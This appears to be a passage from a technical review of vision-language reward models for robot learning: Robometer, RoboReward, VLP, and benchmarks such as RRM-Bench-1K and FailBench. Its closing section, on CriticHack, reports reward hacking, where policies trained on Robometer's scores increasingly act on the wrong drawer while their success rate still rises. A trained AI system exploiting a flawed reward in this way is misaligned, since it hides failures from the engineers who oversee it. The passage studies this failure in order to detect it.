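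The conclusion that filtering by loss fails on frozen features is stronger than the results support. With 40% of labels wrong, keeping the 39% of examples with the smallest losses gave a set that was 95% correct when errors were uniform and 82% correct when they were structured, mixing up similar-looking diseases. Keeping about 60%, as TREND does, gave a set that was only 68% correct under the structured errors.

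The benefit of filtering also depended on the quality of the features. Using labels with 40% structured errors, Li and Wang compared a plain classifier with one trained only on labels that matched a simpler classifier's predictions. Filtering raised accuracy, averaged equally over the diseases, by 6.7 percentage points on ResNet50, which had the weakest features, and by 3.1 points on DINOv2. It made no real difference on BiomedCLIP, a relative of CLIP trained on medical images. So filtering can partly make up for weak features, at least in this task.

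Co-Teaching, the two-network method that TREND extends to three networks, failed more seriously on the skin data, which contain about 54 times as many images of the most common condition as of the rarest. Under structured errors, it stopped recognising three rare conditions altogether because their images had large losses and it discarded them as mislabelled. It did not collapse on the more balanced blood-cell images. Early robot data are similarly unbalanced because hardly any clips show an open drawer, so a filter based on small losses could discard the few correct labels that show success. TREND's demonstrations may protect it from this, because they keep successful behaviour in the policy's training data even when the filter discards it from the reward model's.

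## A VLM trained on robot comparisons: Robometer

Filters such as TREND are designed to remove a VLM's mistakes from the training labels. Training the VLM on robot videos beforehand might prevent many of those mistakes. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM on more than a million recordings of robots and people. Their model, Robometer, takes a video and a written instruction and scores the robot's progress. It can score tasks it has never seen, so a new task doesn't need preference labels or its own reward model.

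### Three outputs from one model

Robometer starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a VLM with 4 billion parameters. In training, it receives an instruction and two videos, each cut to eight frames so that a video's length gives no clue to its quality. Small networks attached to the VLM turn its internal features into three outputs:

1. **Progress:** after each frame of the first video, a number from 0 to 1 for how far the task has got.
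2. **Success:** after each frame of the first video, the probability that the task is complete.
3. **Preference:** after both videos, the probability that the first one follows the instruction better.

Each of the VLM's outputs depends only on the input up to that point, so Robometer can score a robot's progress partway through an attempt. For example, the progress score at the fourth frame uses only the first four frames. Scoring a robot doesn't require a second video.

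Each output has its own loss, and training minimises their sum. For a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, the target progress at frame $t$ is $t/T$, so the fourth of eight frames has a target of 0.5. The network predicts a probability distribution over ten progress bins between 0 and 1, and is trained with a cross-entropy loss. A target of 0.5 lies midway between two bin centres, so the target distribution gives each of those bins a probability of 0.5. The target for success is 0 until the task ends and 1 afterwards. Because people often keep recording after the robot has finished, Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings from each source to estimate when the task usually ends.

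Robometer predicts a preference from both videos together, which lets it compare details directly, whereas a Bradley-Terry model would use the difference between two separate scores. The preference loss is the usual cross-entropy. But the policy trains on the progress score, and the preference loss does not compare progress scores. It can improve them only by changing the features that all three outputs share, and the outputs can still disagree.

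### Learning from failures

Suppose a robot carries a cup towards a shelf and drops it in the fifth of eight frames. The formula $t/T$ would assign a progress of 1 to the final frame, where the cup is on the floor, and a target of 0 for every frame would ignore the successful grasp. Someone would have to grade each frame to get sensible targets. The preference loss only requires knowing which of two recordings is better, which is clear if the other recording shows the cup reaching the shelf. When the first video is a failure without a known progress value, training omits the progress loss.

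Comparisons can also use recordings that end at unpredictable times or have unreliable success labels. Liang and colleagues used more than 170,000 such recordings only for comparisons.

A program builds the pairs in three ways:

- **Different quality:** two attempts at the same task, one more successful than the other.
- **Different tasks:** two videos with different instructions, one of which becomes the instruction for the pair. The matching video is better, and the other has a target progress of 0 throughout.
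- **Rewinding:** a successful video and a copy that runs partly or wholly backwards. The target progress falls as the copy runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

The second and third rules need no failed recordings, but they can produce wrong labels. A video of a robot putting oranges in a basket gets a progress of 0 when paired with the instruction to pick up an orange, even though the robot has picked one up. A reversed video of stirring still looks like stirring. Liang and colleagues don't report how often this happens. Such errors would be feature-dependent noise, since they occur in related tasks and in motions that look alike forwards and backwards.

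The training data cover 21 robot platforms.

| Type of recording | Number |
|---|---|
| Robot data, mostly expert demonstrations | 846,139 |
| Robots and people doing matching tasks | 35,902 |
| Robot successes and failures | 140,299 |
| People only | 37,030 |

The total of 1,059,370 includes some footage more than once, because different camera views and steps of a long task count as separate entries. For one two-armed robot, 34,098 long recordings became 216,911 entries. Simulators produced 73% of the third group, so failures of physical robots are much rarer in the data than one might assume from the total.

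A VLM produced the success labels for 16,812 of the recordings, and Liang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-4B to discard labels that looked wrong. Robometer also starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, so this filter may have kept mistakes that Robometer was already likely to make. These recordings are under 2% of the data, which limits the harm.

### What the preference loss adds

Liang and colleagues retrained the model without the preference loss and tested it on robots and scenes outside the training data. The first column below is the correlation between the score and the frame number in successful videos. The second is Kendall's tau, which here measures how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at a task. The third is the average difference in final score between successes and failures.

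| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's tau | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference loss | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Preference loss, no failed recordings | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Preference loss, with failed recordings | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The correlation with time hardly changes, but it is a poor test of a reward model because a score that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect 1. Without the preference loss, the model came close to doing that, since its score rose during failures almost as much as during successes. Training on comparisons made from successful videos alone corrected much of this, and adding real failures helped further. In simulated household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, where the training data were smaller and better controlled, tau rose from 0.63 to 0.74 with comparisons from successful videos and to 0.92 with real failures added.

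Of the three kinds of pairs, removing those made by rewinding lowered tau on the new robots the most, from 0.64 to 0.48. Tau fell to 0.56 without pairs from different tasks and to 0.59 without pairs of different quality. Replacing the joint comparison with Bradley-Terry lowered tau to 0.33, about the same as using no preference loss.

These differences also affected policy training. On two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, policies learned fastest with the full version of the reward model, which had trained only on other LIBERO tasks. They needed a quarter to half as much practice as policies rewarded only for success.

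The pretrained VLM seems essential for generalisation. Liang and colleagues trained an enlarged version of ReWiND, a transformer on frozen image and text features, with the same progress and preference losses. Its tau on the new robots was only 0.01. But this network had only 500 million parameters, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of size.

### Grading whole episodes: RoboReward

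Robometer's data include 45,072 examples from RoboReward, an earlier reward model that grades an entire episode from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had the same shortage of failures in *ROBOREWARD*, because large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. They made failures by cutting videos short and by changing the instructions paired with them, so that a video of a pepper going into a pot became a poor attempt at putting it on a shelf. A VLM then checked the grade of each new example. Robometer's data also include 7,337 runs from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots' attempts.

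Lee and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-VL on these grades and tested them on 2,831 episodes whose grades people had checked. The version with 8 billion parameters was off by 0.67 of a grade on average, the smallest error among 22 models. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.69, and the 4-billion-parameter version had an error of 0.85.

Removing the artificial failures raised the smaller model's overall error substantially, to 1.45, presumably because every demonstration in its training data then had a grade of 5. On RoboArena's natural failures, though, the error was 0.80 without the artificial failures in training and 0.81 with them. Much of the overall gain may therefore come from recognising failures made by the same procedure as those in the training data. RoboArena uses only one type of robot, so it can't show whether the artificial failures help with others.

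### Robots and scenes outside training

Liang and colleagues recorded their test videos at three universities. Some of the robots were missing from Robometer's training data, and none of the scenes appeared in any tested model's data. The paper gives the number of recordings as 976 in one place and 571 in another.

| Model | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, estimating progress from shuffled frames | 0.19 |
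| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.47 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained only on RoboReward's data | 0.55 |
| Robometer | 0.64 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.64 would mean that 82% of pairs were in the right order. Robometer's training method accounts for 0.05 of its advantage over the smaller RoboReward, and its larger dataset accounts for 0.09. Robometer's tau ranged from 0.48 on a pair of Koch arms to 0.87 on an SO-101 arm, but some of these robots had only a few dozen recordings.

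Liang and colleagues also ran the RL-VLM-F prompt on GPT-5 mini and compared its choices with Robometer's preference output, using 500 pairs from each of six sets of recordings. When the two videos showed attempts of different quality at the same task, RL-VLM-F chose correctly 55.5% of the time and Robometer 82.5%. When the videos showed different tasks, the averages were 65.1% and 97.6%.

RL-VLM-F used only the last frame of each video, while Robometer used eight. The prompt also let GPT-5 mini answer that there was no difference, and the paper's definition of accuracy seems to count such answers as wrong. These choices probably explain part of the gap. GPT-5 mini's second place in RoboReward's benchmark also suggests that its accuracy depends heavily on how the question is asked. A fairer test would give GPT-5 mini the same eight frames from each video.

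These tests come from the Robometer paper itself. RRM-Bench-1K provides an independent test, and CriticHack examines what happens when policies are trained against such models.

### Policies trained on the scores

Lee and colleagues used RoboReward to improve a policy on a physical WidowX arm. The policy, which had learned from demonstrations, turns random noise into actions. They used a method called DSRL, which trains a small network to choose the noise and leaves the policy unchanged. In one condition, a person rewarded each successful episode. In the others, RoboReward or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google VLM built for robotics, graded each episode from 1 to 5. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

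| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward was much better than the general robotics model on both tasks. On the drawer task, it came close to the person, with only two fewer successes in 20 trials. On the toy task, the person's rewards led to five more successes than RoboReward's.

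Liang and colleagues used the same method on a Franka arm to improve π0, a large pretrained robot policy. The robot had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The reward at each step was the predicted progress minus 1, so taking longer lowered the total reward. The episode ended when Robometer's success output passed 0.6, and people only had to reset the scene. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, the success rate had risen from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with the smaller RoboReward.

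During this training, Robometer flagged 18 successes, all correctly, while RoboReward flagged 51, of which 45 were false. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot moved an object other than the bowl named in the instruction (a wrong-object failure). These false successes ended episodes early and rewarded the wrong behaviour.

In a second task, the robot had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward, which often counted corn that had landed beside the pot as correctly placed. Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to grade finished episodes, but this experiment used it to score every step and determine when to end the episode. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, and Liang and colleagues report no repeated training runs on the physical robot.

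Robometer also helped policies learn from stored recordings. Policies learned two tasks on an SO-101 arm, which was not in Robometer's training data, from a mixture of successful and failed attempts. With Robometer's scores, they succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as with the better of two alternatives, RoboReward's scores and a reward for success alone.

Robometer had a perfect record on one task, but in a separate test on 100 recordings of seven tasks, it detected 77% of failures on average and wrongly flagged 30% of successes. Towel folding was the hardest task, with 54% of failures detected and 44% of successes flagged. Liang and colleagues note that the model can't detect a weak grip or excessive force until the effect becomes visible.

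### A smaller preference model: VLP

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained *VLP*, a preference model, on a much smaller, entirely simulated dataset. VLP keeps CLIP frozen and adds a transformer that combines the image and text features into one score for the whole video. It then compares two videos' scores with the Bradley-Terry formula.

For each of the 50 Meta-World tasks, scripted programs produced 32 expert runs, 32 that stopped about halfway and 32 with random actions, 4,800 in all. Three rules turned these runs into preferences:

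- If both videos and the instruction come from the same task, the better run wins.
- If both videos come from one task and the instruction from another, they tie.
- If the videos come from different tasks, the one that matches the instruction wins, even if it shows random actions and the other shows an expert.

The last rule may reward a model for recognising the scene instead of the robot's behaviour, because Meta-World tasks often involve different objects. Robometer's different-task pairs carry a similar risk, and Liang and colleagues drew half of them from a single source to make such shortcuts harder to use.

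Liu and colleagues trained VLP on 45 tasks and tested it on the other five. It agreed with a scripted teacher on 97.4% of pairs, compared with 57.4% for a reward based on CLIP similarity. So frozen features can support accurate preferences on new tasks, at least within one simulator and after training on many related tasks. The pairs were probably easy, since Liu and colleagues sorted each task's runs into two clusters and took one clip from each cluster.

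They then used three existing methods to train policies with 100 labels per task, from either VLP or the scripted teacher. The table gives success rates averaged over the five tasks and five runs.

| Method | Scripted labels | VLP labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model first, then policy (P-IQL) | 62.9% | 71.0% |
| Inverse preference learning | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| Contrastive preference learning, as in PLARE | 78.0% | 83.8% |

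VLP's labels led to better policies than the scripted labels did, even though the comparison treats the scripted labels as correct. Liu and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's reward describes some tasks badly. But the two sets of labels were almost the same. For pressing a button, they differed on seven pairs in 100, yet success with the first method rose from 72.6% to 90.1%. Either a few labels mattered a great deal or the results vary more between runs than the averages show. The results are good evidence that VLP can replace the scripted teacher on these tasks, but weaker evidence that VLP is better.

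### What a new task costs

For these models, "sample efficiency" means that a new task needs few or no labels once the model has been trained on a very large labelled or constructed dataset. Liu and colleagues describe this as a shift from repeated annotation of each task to "one-time, per-domain data collection".

| System | Data collected beforehand | Human preference labels for a new task |
|---|---|---|
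| PEBBLE | None | 2,500 or more on Meta-World |
| RL-VLM-F | No robot data | None, but up to 20,000 VLM labels |
| VLP | 4,320 scripted runs of 45 tasks | None |
| RoboReward | 45,072 graded episodes | None |
| Robometer | 1,059,370 recordings | None |

Most of Robometer's recordings already existed, and the rules for building pairs needed no new human labels. Training took about two days on four GPUs, but collecting the recordings took far more work. If they averaged ten seconds each, they would total about 2,900 hours, though repeated views and overlapping segments reduce the real figure. Anyone who downloads the finished model can skip this work, but a laboratory with an unusual robot or task might have to repeat some of it.

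How much a reward model saves on a new task depends on how many labels the task would otherwise need. VLP's policies learned from 100 labels per task, which a person could give in about seven minutes at the pace of the 2017 backflip experiment. RoboReward's physical experiments ran for 6,000 steps per task in episodes of at most 70 steps, so the person had to judge at least 86 episodes. This is far fewer labels than PEBBLE's budgets, mainly because the policy could already roughly do the task. For a single task of this kind, paying someone to watch would be cheaper than building a reward model. The large dataset makes more sense when many laboratories share the model or when robots practise without supervision.

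Using no new labels also lowers accuracy. On RoboFAC, a collection of successful and failed robot runs, Robometer's tau was 0.44 without further training. Fine-tuning on that collection for only 500 steps of eight examples each raised it to 0.79. Qwen3-VL without Robometer's earlier training, fine-tuned in the same way, reached a tau of 0.07, although its scores correlated well with time. Robometer's earlier training therefore made the new labels far more useful.

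Errors in the large dataset can also affect many tasks at once. When a rater misjudges clips of one task, the error usually affects only that task's reward model. If a rule for building pairs causes Robometer to undervalue a useful intermediate step, the mistake can recur wherever that step occurs, and nothing corrects it without new labels. None of the three papers varied the error rate of the pretraining labels, so it is unknown how much label error the models can tolerate.

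## What 27 current evaluators misjudge: RRM-Bench-1K

RRM-Bench-1K tests 27 evaluators on the same 1,117 videos of real robots. It comes from Liang and colleagues at the National University of Singapore, who also surveyed 114 reward models but did not build Robometer. Nineteen of the evaluators are reward models made for robots, including Robometer and RoboReward. Seven are general VLMs, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The last, Jev 1.14, returns probabilities over fixed answers instead of text.

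The videos come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs learned policies on physical robots. They cover 52 tasks and five types of robot, and nobody staged the failures.

### What the labels record

For each task, annotators listed the conditions in the instruction, such as each book being on the shelf. They then marked when the robot met a condition, failed an attempt or undid earlier work, and a program turned these marks into a score over time. The score drops if a shelved book falls to the floor. Annotators also labelled whether each camera view shows enough to judge the task. Of the 1,117 videos, 715 show enough, 374 show only part of what is needed, and 28 do not show enough.

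Four sets of videos separate success from the signs that usually come with it:

- Motion without effect: the robot wipes the table, but the stain remains.
- A broken constraint: the robot picks up, carries and releases an object cleanly, but into the wrong basket.
- A lost achievement: the robot shelves a book and later knocks it off.
- A missing view: the camera does not show the part of the scene that decides the outcome.

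In the first two sets, the failed run should score lower than a successful one. In the third, the score should drop when the achievement is lost. In the fourth, the evaluator should abstain or become less certain.

### Whole runs

The best evaluators rank finished runs well. In the 28 tasks where some runs got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete run 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Flora-Rewarder, a trained reward model with 27 billion parameters, did so 75% of the time.

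Final scores are also useful for selecting fully completed runs. Among the top tenth of runs by score, 100% were fully complete for Robometer, 93% for RoboReward and 87% for GPT-6.1 Sol, while 47% would be expected in a random selection.

Evaluators differed more on 34 failed runs in which the robot's motion had no effect or broke a constraint. Liang and colleagues counted how many of these each evaluator scored at least as high as a typical successful run of the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 9% for Robometer and 12% for Claude Opus 5.5, but 72% for VLAC-8B, another trained reward model. The best four differ by only one to three runs.

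### Lost progress

A policy that trains on a score at every step also needs that score to fall when something goes wrong. Liang and colleagues tested this by comparing frames one second apart and checking only the direction of change. They adapted this approach from *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), which avoids exact percentages because tasks have no common scale for partial completion. The true score changed in 17,381 of these pairs and fell in 1,702 (9.8%).

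An evaluator that always predicted a rise would therefore be right 90% of the time and miss every setback. A better measure for falls is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of predicted falls that were real, with recall $R$, the share of real falls that the evaluator predicted:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

F1 is 1 for a perfect evaluator and is low if either precision or recall is low. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best F1 with one camera, 0.366. It predicted about 33 falls for every 100 real ones, and 24 of those predictions were correct, so its precision was 0.74 and its recall was 0.24.

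In the table, Kendall's tau measures how well final scores rank the runs of a task. The general VLMs received all the frames of a video at once. VLAC-Cut is a reward model trained on recordings that include failures and recoveries.

| Evaluator | Correlation with time | Kendall's tau | Precision on falls | Recall on falls | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
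| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| RoboReward | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

An evaluator that predicted a fall at every step would have an F1 of 0.18, and five of the 18 trained or specialised evaluators tested with one camera scored lower. RoboReward's output stayed the same in 73% of the steps, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes. Most of the others had the opposite problem, and the median specialised evaluator predicted a fall in a quarter of the steps where the task was advancing.

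The labels make these results look somewhat worse than they are. About half of the falls mark the end of a failed attempt, when the benchmark removes the credit given during that attempt. An evaluator that never raised its score during the attempt has no increase to reverse, but the test still counts its unchanged score as a miss. The frames are also only one second apart, and VLMs do badly on such close pairs in SPEAR's tests. A system that trains on well-separated pairs would avoid many of these errors.

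How often the models detected a fall in progress depended heavily on its cause. General VLMs detected drops and failed releases more often than their overall rate of predicting falls would suggest, but they barely exceeded that rate for placements at the wrong destination. They caught between 4% and 35% of wrong placements when given frames in pairs, and at most 6% when given whole videos. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full progress when the robot put a product into the wrong basket. The robot-specific models did somewhat better on wrong placements, but none caught more than half.

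Only 66 falls were losses of something the robot had already achieved, and they came from seven runs. Robometer caught 55% of them and RoboReward caught none. VLAC-Cut caught only 15%, although it had the best F1 of the robot-specific models with one camera. Overall F1 is therefore a poor guide to whether an evaluator would notice that a finished task had been undone, though seven runs are too few to rank the evaluators reliably.

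Larger models were not much better. Liang and colleagues compared smaller and larger versions within each series of robot-specific models. The larger version's Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls, was between 0.007 lower and 0.027 higher. The comparisons go only from 2, 3 or 4 billion parameters to 8 billion, so they do not rule out gains from much larger models, but they suggest that a modest increase in size cannot replace training on the right kinds of failure.

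### Why correlation with time misleads

Correlation with time, also called value-order correlation, is still a common test of reward models on successful demonstrations.

Correlation with time can rank a wrong progress score above a correct one. Suppose a robot has to shelve four books and one falls off partway through, so that at seven equally spaced moments the shelf holds 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 4 books. A score that depends only on elapsed time and rises steadily has a correlation of 1.00, but it misses the fall, so its F1 for detecting falls is 0. A score equal to the number of books on the shelf catches the fall, but its correlation is only 0.92.

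Liang and colleagues included such a clock in their tests. Its correlation with time was 1.000, higher than any evaluator's, but its Kendall's tau and F1 for falls were both zero. Among the trained models, RoboReward came closest to this pattern, with a correlation of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.07.

The difference matters in runs that do not go smoothly. Robometer's score followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task in 75% of 131 runs that included a setback or ended unfinished, compared with 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. In one of the runs, the robot knocked over the whole bookshelf after 19.6 seconds. Liang and colleagues plotted nine evaluators' scores for that run. Five scores dropped almost to zero, but two ended higher than before the accident.

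*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes playing a successful video forwards and then backwards. The score should rise in the first half and fall in the second. If an evaluator only tracks elapsed time, its score keeps rising, so it gets +1 for the first half and −1 for the second, which average to 0. But a reversed video is an unusual kind of setback. Robometer was trained on rewound videos, and an evaluator can recognise a rewound video without being able to recognise a dropped cup.

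RoboValue therefore also tests evaluators on staged mistakes that the robot ignores, corrects, or tries and fails to correct. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90 for following progress but only 13 for failure and recovery, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67 and −2. Flora-Rewarder had the best failure and recovery score among evaluators given no demonstration of the task, at 16. Each score combines several measures, so it is not a percentage of correct answers. The scores still show the same weakness on a separate set of 35 tasks.

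### The question changes the answer

Liang and colleagues queried each general VLM in two ways. In pair queries, the VLM received two frames one second apart and had to say whether the task had advanced or gone backwards. In sequence queries, it received all the frames in order and gave each a completion score from 0 to 100.

With sequence queries, all seven VLMs were right more often when they predicted a fall, but they detected fewer of the actual falls. Claude Opus 5.5's precision rose from 0.26 to 0.70, while its recall dropped from 0.33 to 0.24. Jev 1.14 gave the same direction under both kinds of query in only 65% of steps. A VLM's label accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a test with one prompt may be a poor guide to accuracy with another.

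Sequence queries also include later parts of the video, which a robot doesn't have in the middle of an attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol got its best F1, 0.366, with these queries. With pair queries, which can run during an attempt, its F1 was 0.340, and it raised about 73 false alarms for every 100 real falls, compared with about 9 with sequence queries.

### When the camera misses the decisive part

To isolate the effect of camera view, Liang and colleagues compared videos of the same run from two cameras, one that showed enough to judge the run and one that did not. Macro-F1 was lower with the poorer view for 24 of 26 evaluators.

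None of the evaluators could report that the view was insufficient. The general VLMs couldn't because the prompt required a direction or a number, with no option to abstain. VLMs often abstain when a prompt allows it, as they did in the tests of RL-VLM-F and SPEAR. The benchmark therefore shows that current reward interfaces lack this option, not that VLMs are unable to use it.

Without that answer, a low score can mean either that the robot failed or that the camera didn't show that it succeeded. In one successful run, the robot put a bottle opener in a drawer and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the run a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which did not show the opener going in. A policy trained on the wrist camera's score would get almost no reward for doing the task correctly.

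The opposite error also occurred. On 22 videos that showed nothing relevant to the task, six of the seven VLMs still reported progress in 55% to 99% of pair queries. With sequence queries, their scores hardly changed. That is sensible when the video shows nothing relevant, but the test counted it as wrong because the robot was making progress out of view.

More cameras helped some evaluators considerably. On 205 clips with three synchronised views, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for falls under pair queries rose from 0.35 to 0.51. Its Macro-F1 was also higher than that of a majority vote over its separate answers for each view, so it was combining information from the views. But for models with a designated main camera, changing which camera was the main one altered their predictions more than rerunning the same input did.

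### Behaviour that people reject

A robot can meet every listed condition and still do the task badly. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* that reward models give such behaviour too much credit because their training data contain too few real failures.

They compared three reward models' scores with people's ratings of real robot runs from RoboArena, using 723 tasks with two to six runs each. The models were ReWiND, retrained on a large collection of demonstrations; Robo-Dopamine, a VLM fine-tuned to judge progress; and GVL, which has a VLM, here GPT-5, score a video's frames in shuffled order so that it cannot rely on their position.

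The models matched human judgments on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for pouring and reorienting objects, and to between 52% and 62% for tool use. Chance agreement is 50%. The tool-use figure comes from only 47 tasks. Tian and colleagues added up each model's scores over the whole run, which can favour a robot that makes early progress over one that finishes better, so this scoring method may explain some of the disagreement.

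Two examples show errors that the numbers don't capture. In one, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it down without touching a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, yet all three models gave high rewards. In another, a robot spilled nuts while pouring them onto a plate, but the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

Tian and colleagues then added examples of failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. For pouring and tool use, accuracy improved by about 10% only when the prompt also included a reward for each moment of a failed run. They selected those rewards using people's preferences on the same tasks, so the gain might be smaller on tasks nobody has rated.

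One objection is that the models misjudge runs because they lack information, such as contact forces, rather than examples of failure. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge these runs without force readings. That answer is fair for spilled nuts, which are plainly visible, but weaker for a peg that stops just short of its hole.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 VLM-based judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources and found that visibility strongly affected their accuracy. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, but no judge exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success often depends on contact between small parts. Cropping the video to the decisive region raised Gemini's average by about two points without training.

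The RRM-Bench-1K results also complicate the call for more failure data. Five judges trained for robotics or failure detection could be compared directly with their base models, and all five did worse. They may have learned to recognise how the failures in their training data were produced, as RoboReward's results suggested. Robometer ranked runs better when its training included recorded failures, so the source and variety of the failures probably matter more than their number.

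Some reward models err towards failure instead. In *OSCAR* (2026), a VLM judged 100 real RoboArena clips and wrongly passed 10% of the failures, but it missed about a third of the successes. An engineer would need to check which way a judge errs before correcting for it.

### Errors that a second VLM would repeat

A VLM can correct more of another's mistakes when the two share fewer of them. Navasardyan and colleagues measured this overlap by dividing the number of attempts that two judges both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. The average over all pairs was 0.28, which suggests that most mistakes are not shared.

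That average is only partly reassuring, because the two best judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, shared more errors than chance would predict. Their figure was 0.27, whereas independent mistakes at their error rates would give about 0.14. By a rough calculation, Gemma was wrong on 24% of all attempts but on about 41% of those that Gemini got wrong, which makes it less useful for correcting Gemini's mistakes.

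A majority vote of the three best judges scored 0.78, and the best judge alone scored 0.76. If their mistakes had been independent, the vote should have reached about 0.82. On contact-rich assembly, the vote scored 0.55, below the best single judge's 0.60. Excluding two judges that called almost everything a failure, the remaining 11 all misjudged the same 59 attempts, so no vote among them could have corrected those.

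RRM-Bench-1K does not report how often two evaluators fail on the same step, but its results suggest that many evaluators make the same errors. General VLMs from three companies had trouble with wrong destinations. When a robot went through the motion of watering a plant without watering it, six of the nine evaluators shown kept or raised their scores. A second VLM with the same prompt and camera would probably repeat many of these errors.

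A robot-specific model might catch some wrong placements that general VLMs miss, and another camera can show what neither could judge from the first view. Checking for contact may require a force sensor or a person at the robot.

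## What training does to the reward model's errors: CriticHack

Offline benchmarks such as RRM-Bench-1K test reward models on existing recordings. Training changes how often a policy produces each kind of behaviour, so a reward model's rare mistake can become a common one. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this change in *CRITICHACK* by training robot policies on Robometer's rewards and counting the policies' behaviours before and after.

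Engineers usually trust a reward model if it scores successes above failures and if the policy's success rate rises during training. Luo and colleagues found that a reward model can pass both checks while the robot increasingly acts on the wrong object.

### The wrong drawer

In the main task, a simulated robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the episode counts as a wrong-object failure. The outcomes come from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward models never receive.

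The policy is a diffusion policy, which refines random noise step by step into a short sequence of actions. Trained only on demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then gave it 5,040 practice episodes. The reward at the end of each episode was Robometer's estimate of the probability that the task was complete. In control runs, the reward was the simulator's completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer has opened.

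The table gives changes in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

With the completion signal, the change in wrong-object failures is within error of zero. Luo and colleagues later added three runs with Robometer and three with the completion signal. All eight Robometer runs raised wrong-object failures by at least 7.4 points, and none of the eight control runs raised them by more than 4.1.

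Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, had criticised RoboReward for rewarding a robot that moved the wrong object, but Robometer has the same fault. In a separate set of drawer episodes, Robometer's score passed 0.6, the threshold at which the published recipe ends an episode, in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

The success rate rose from 17% to 27%, so an engineer watching only that number would have missed the new wrong-object failures. Most of these replaced other kinds of failure and so did not lower the success rate. Luo and colleagues found this by comparing the same test episodes before and after training, in a second drawer layout with a different starting policy. Across five runs, 302 episodes changed from other failures to successes, 189 from other failures to wrong-object failures, and only 45 from successes to wrong-object failures.

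The effect also appeared when Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies, without further training, on a physical Franka arm with a matching cabinet. They ran 120 trials per condition.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap between the two trained groups has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is much more certain than its size. The set-up also made it easy for the error to grow. The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer almost as often as the right one in simulation, perhaps partly because the upper drawer was open.

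### How a high accuracy score hid the error

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well a score separates two groups, here successes and failures. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

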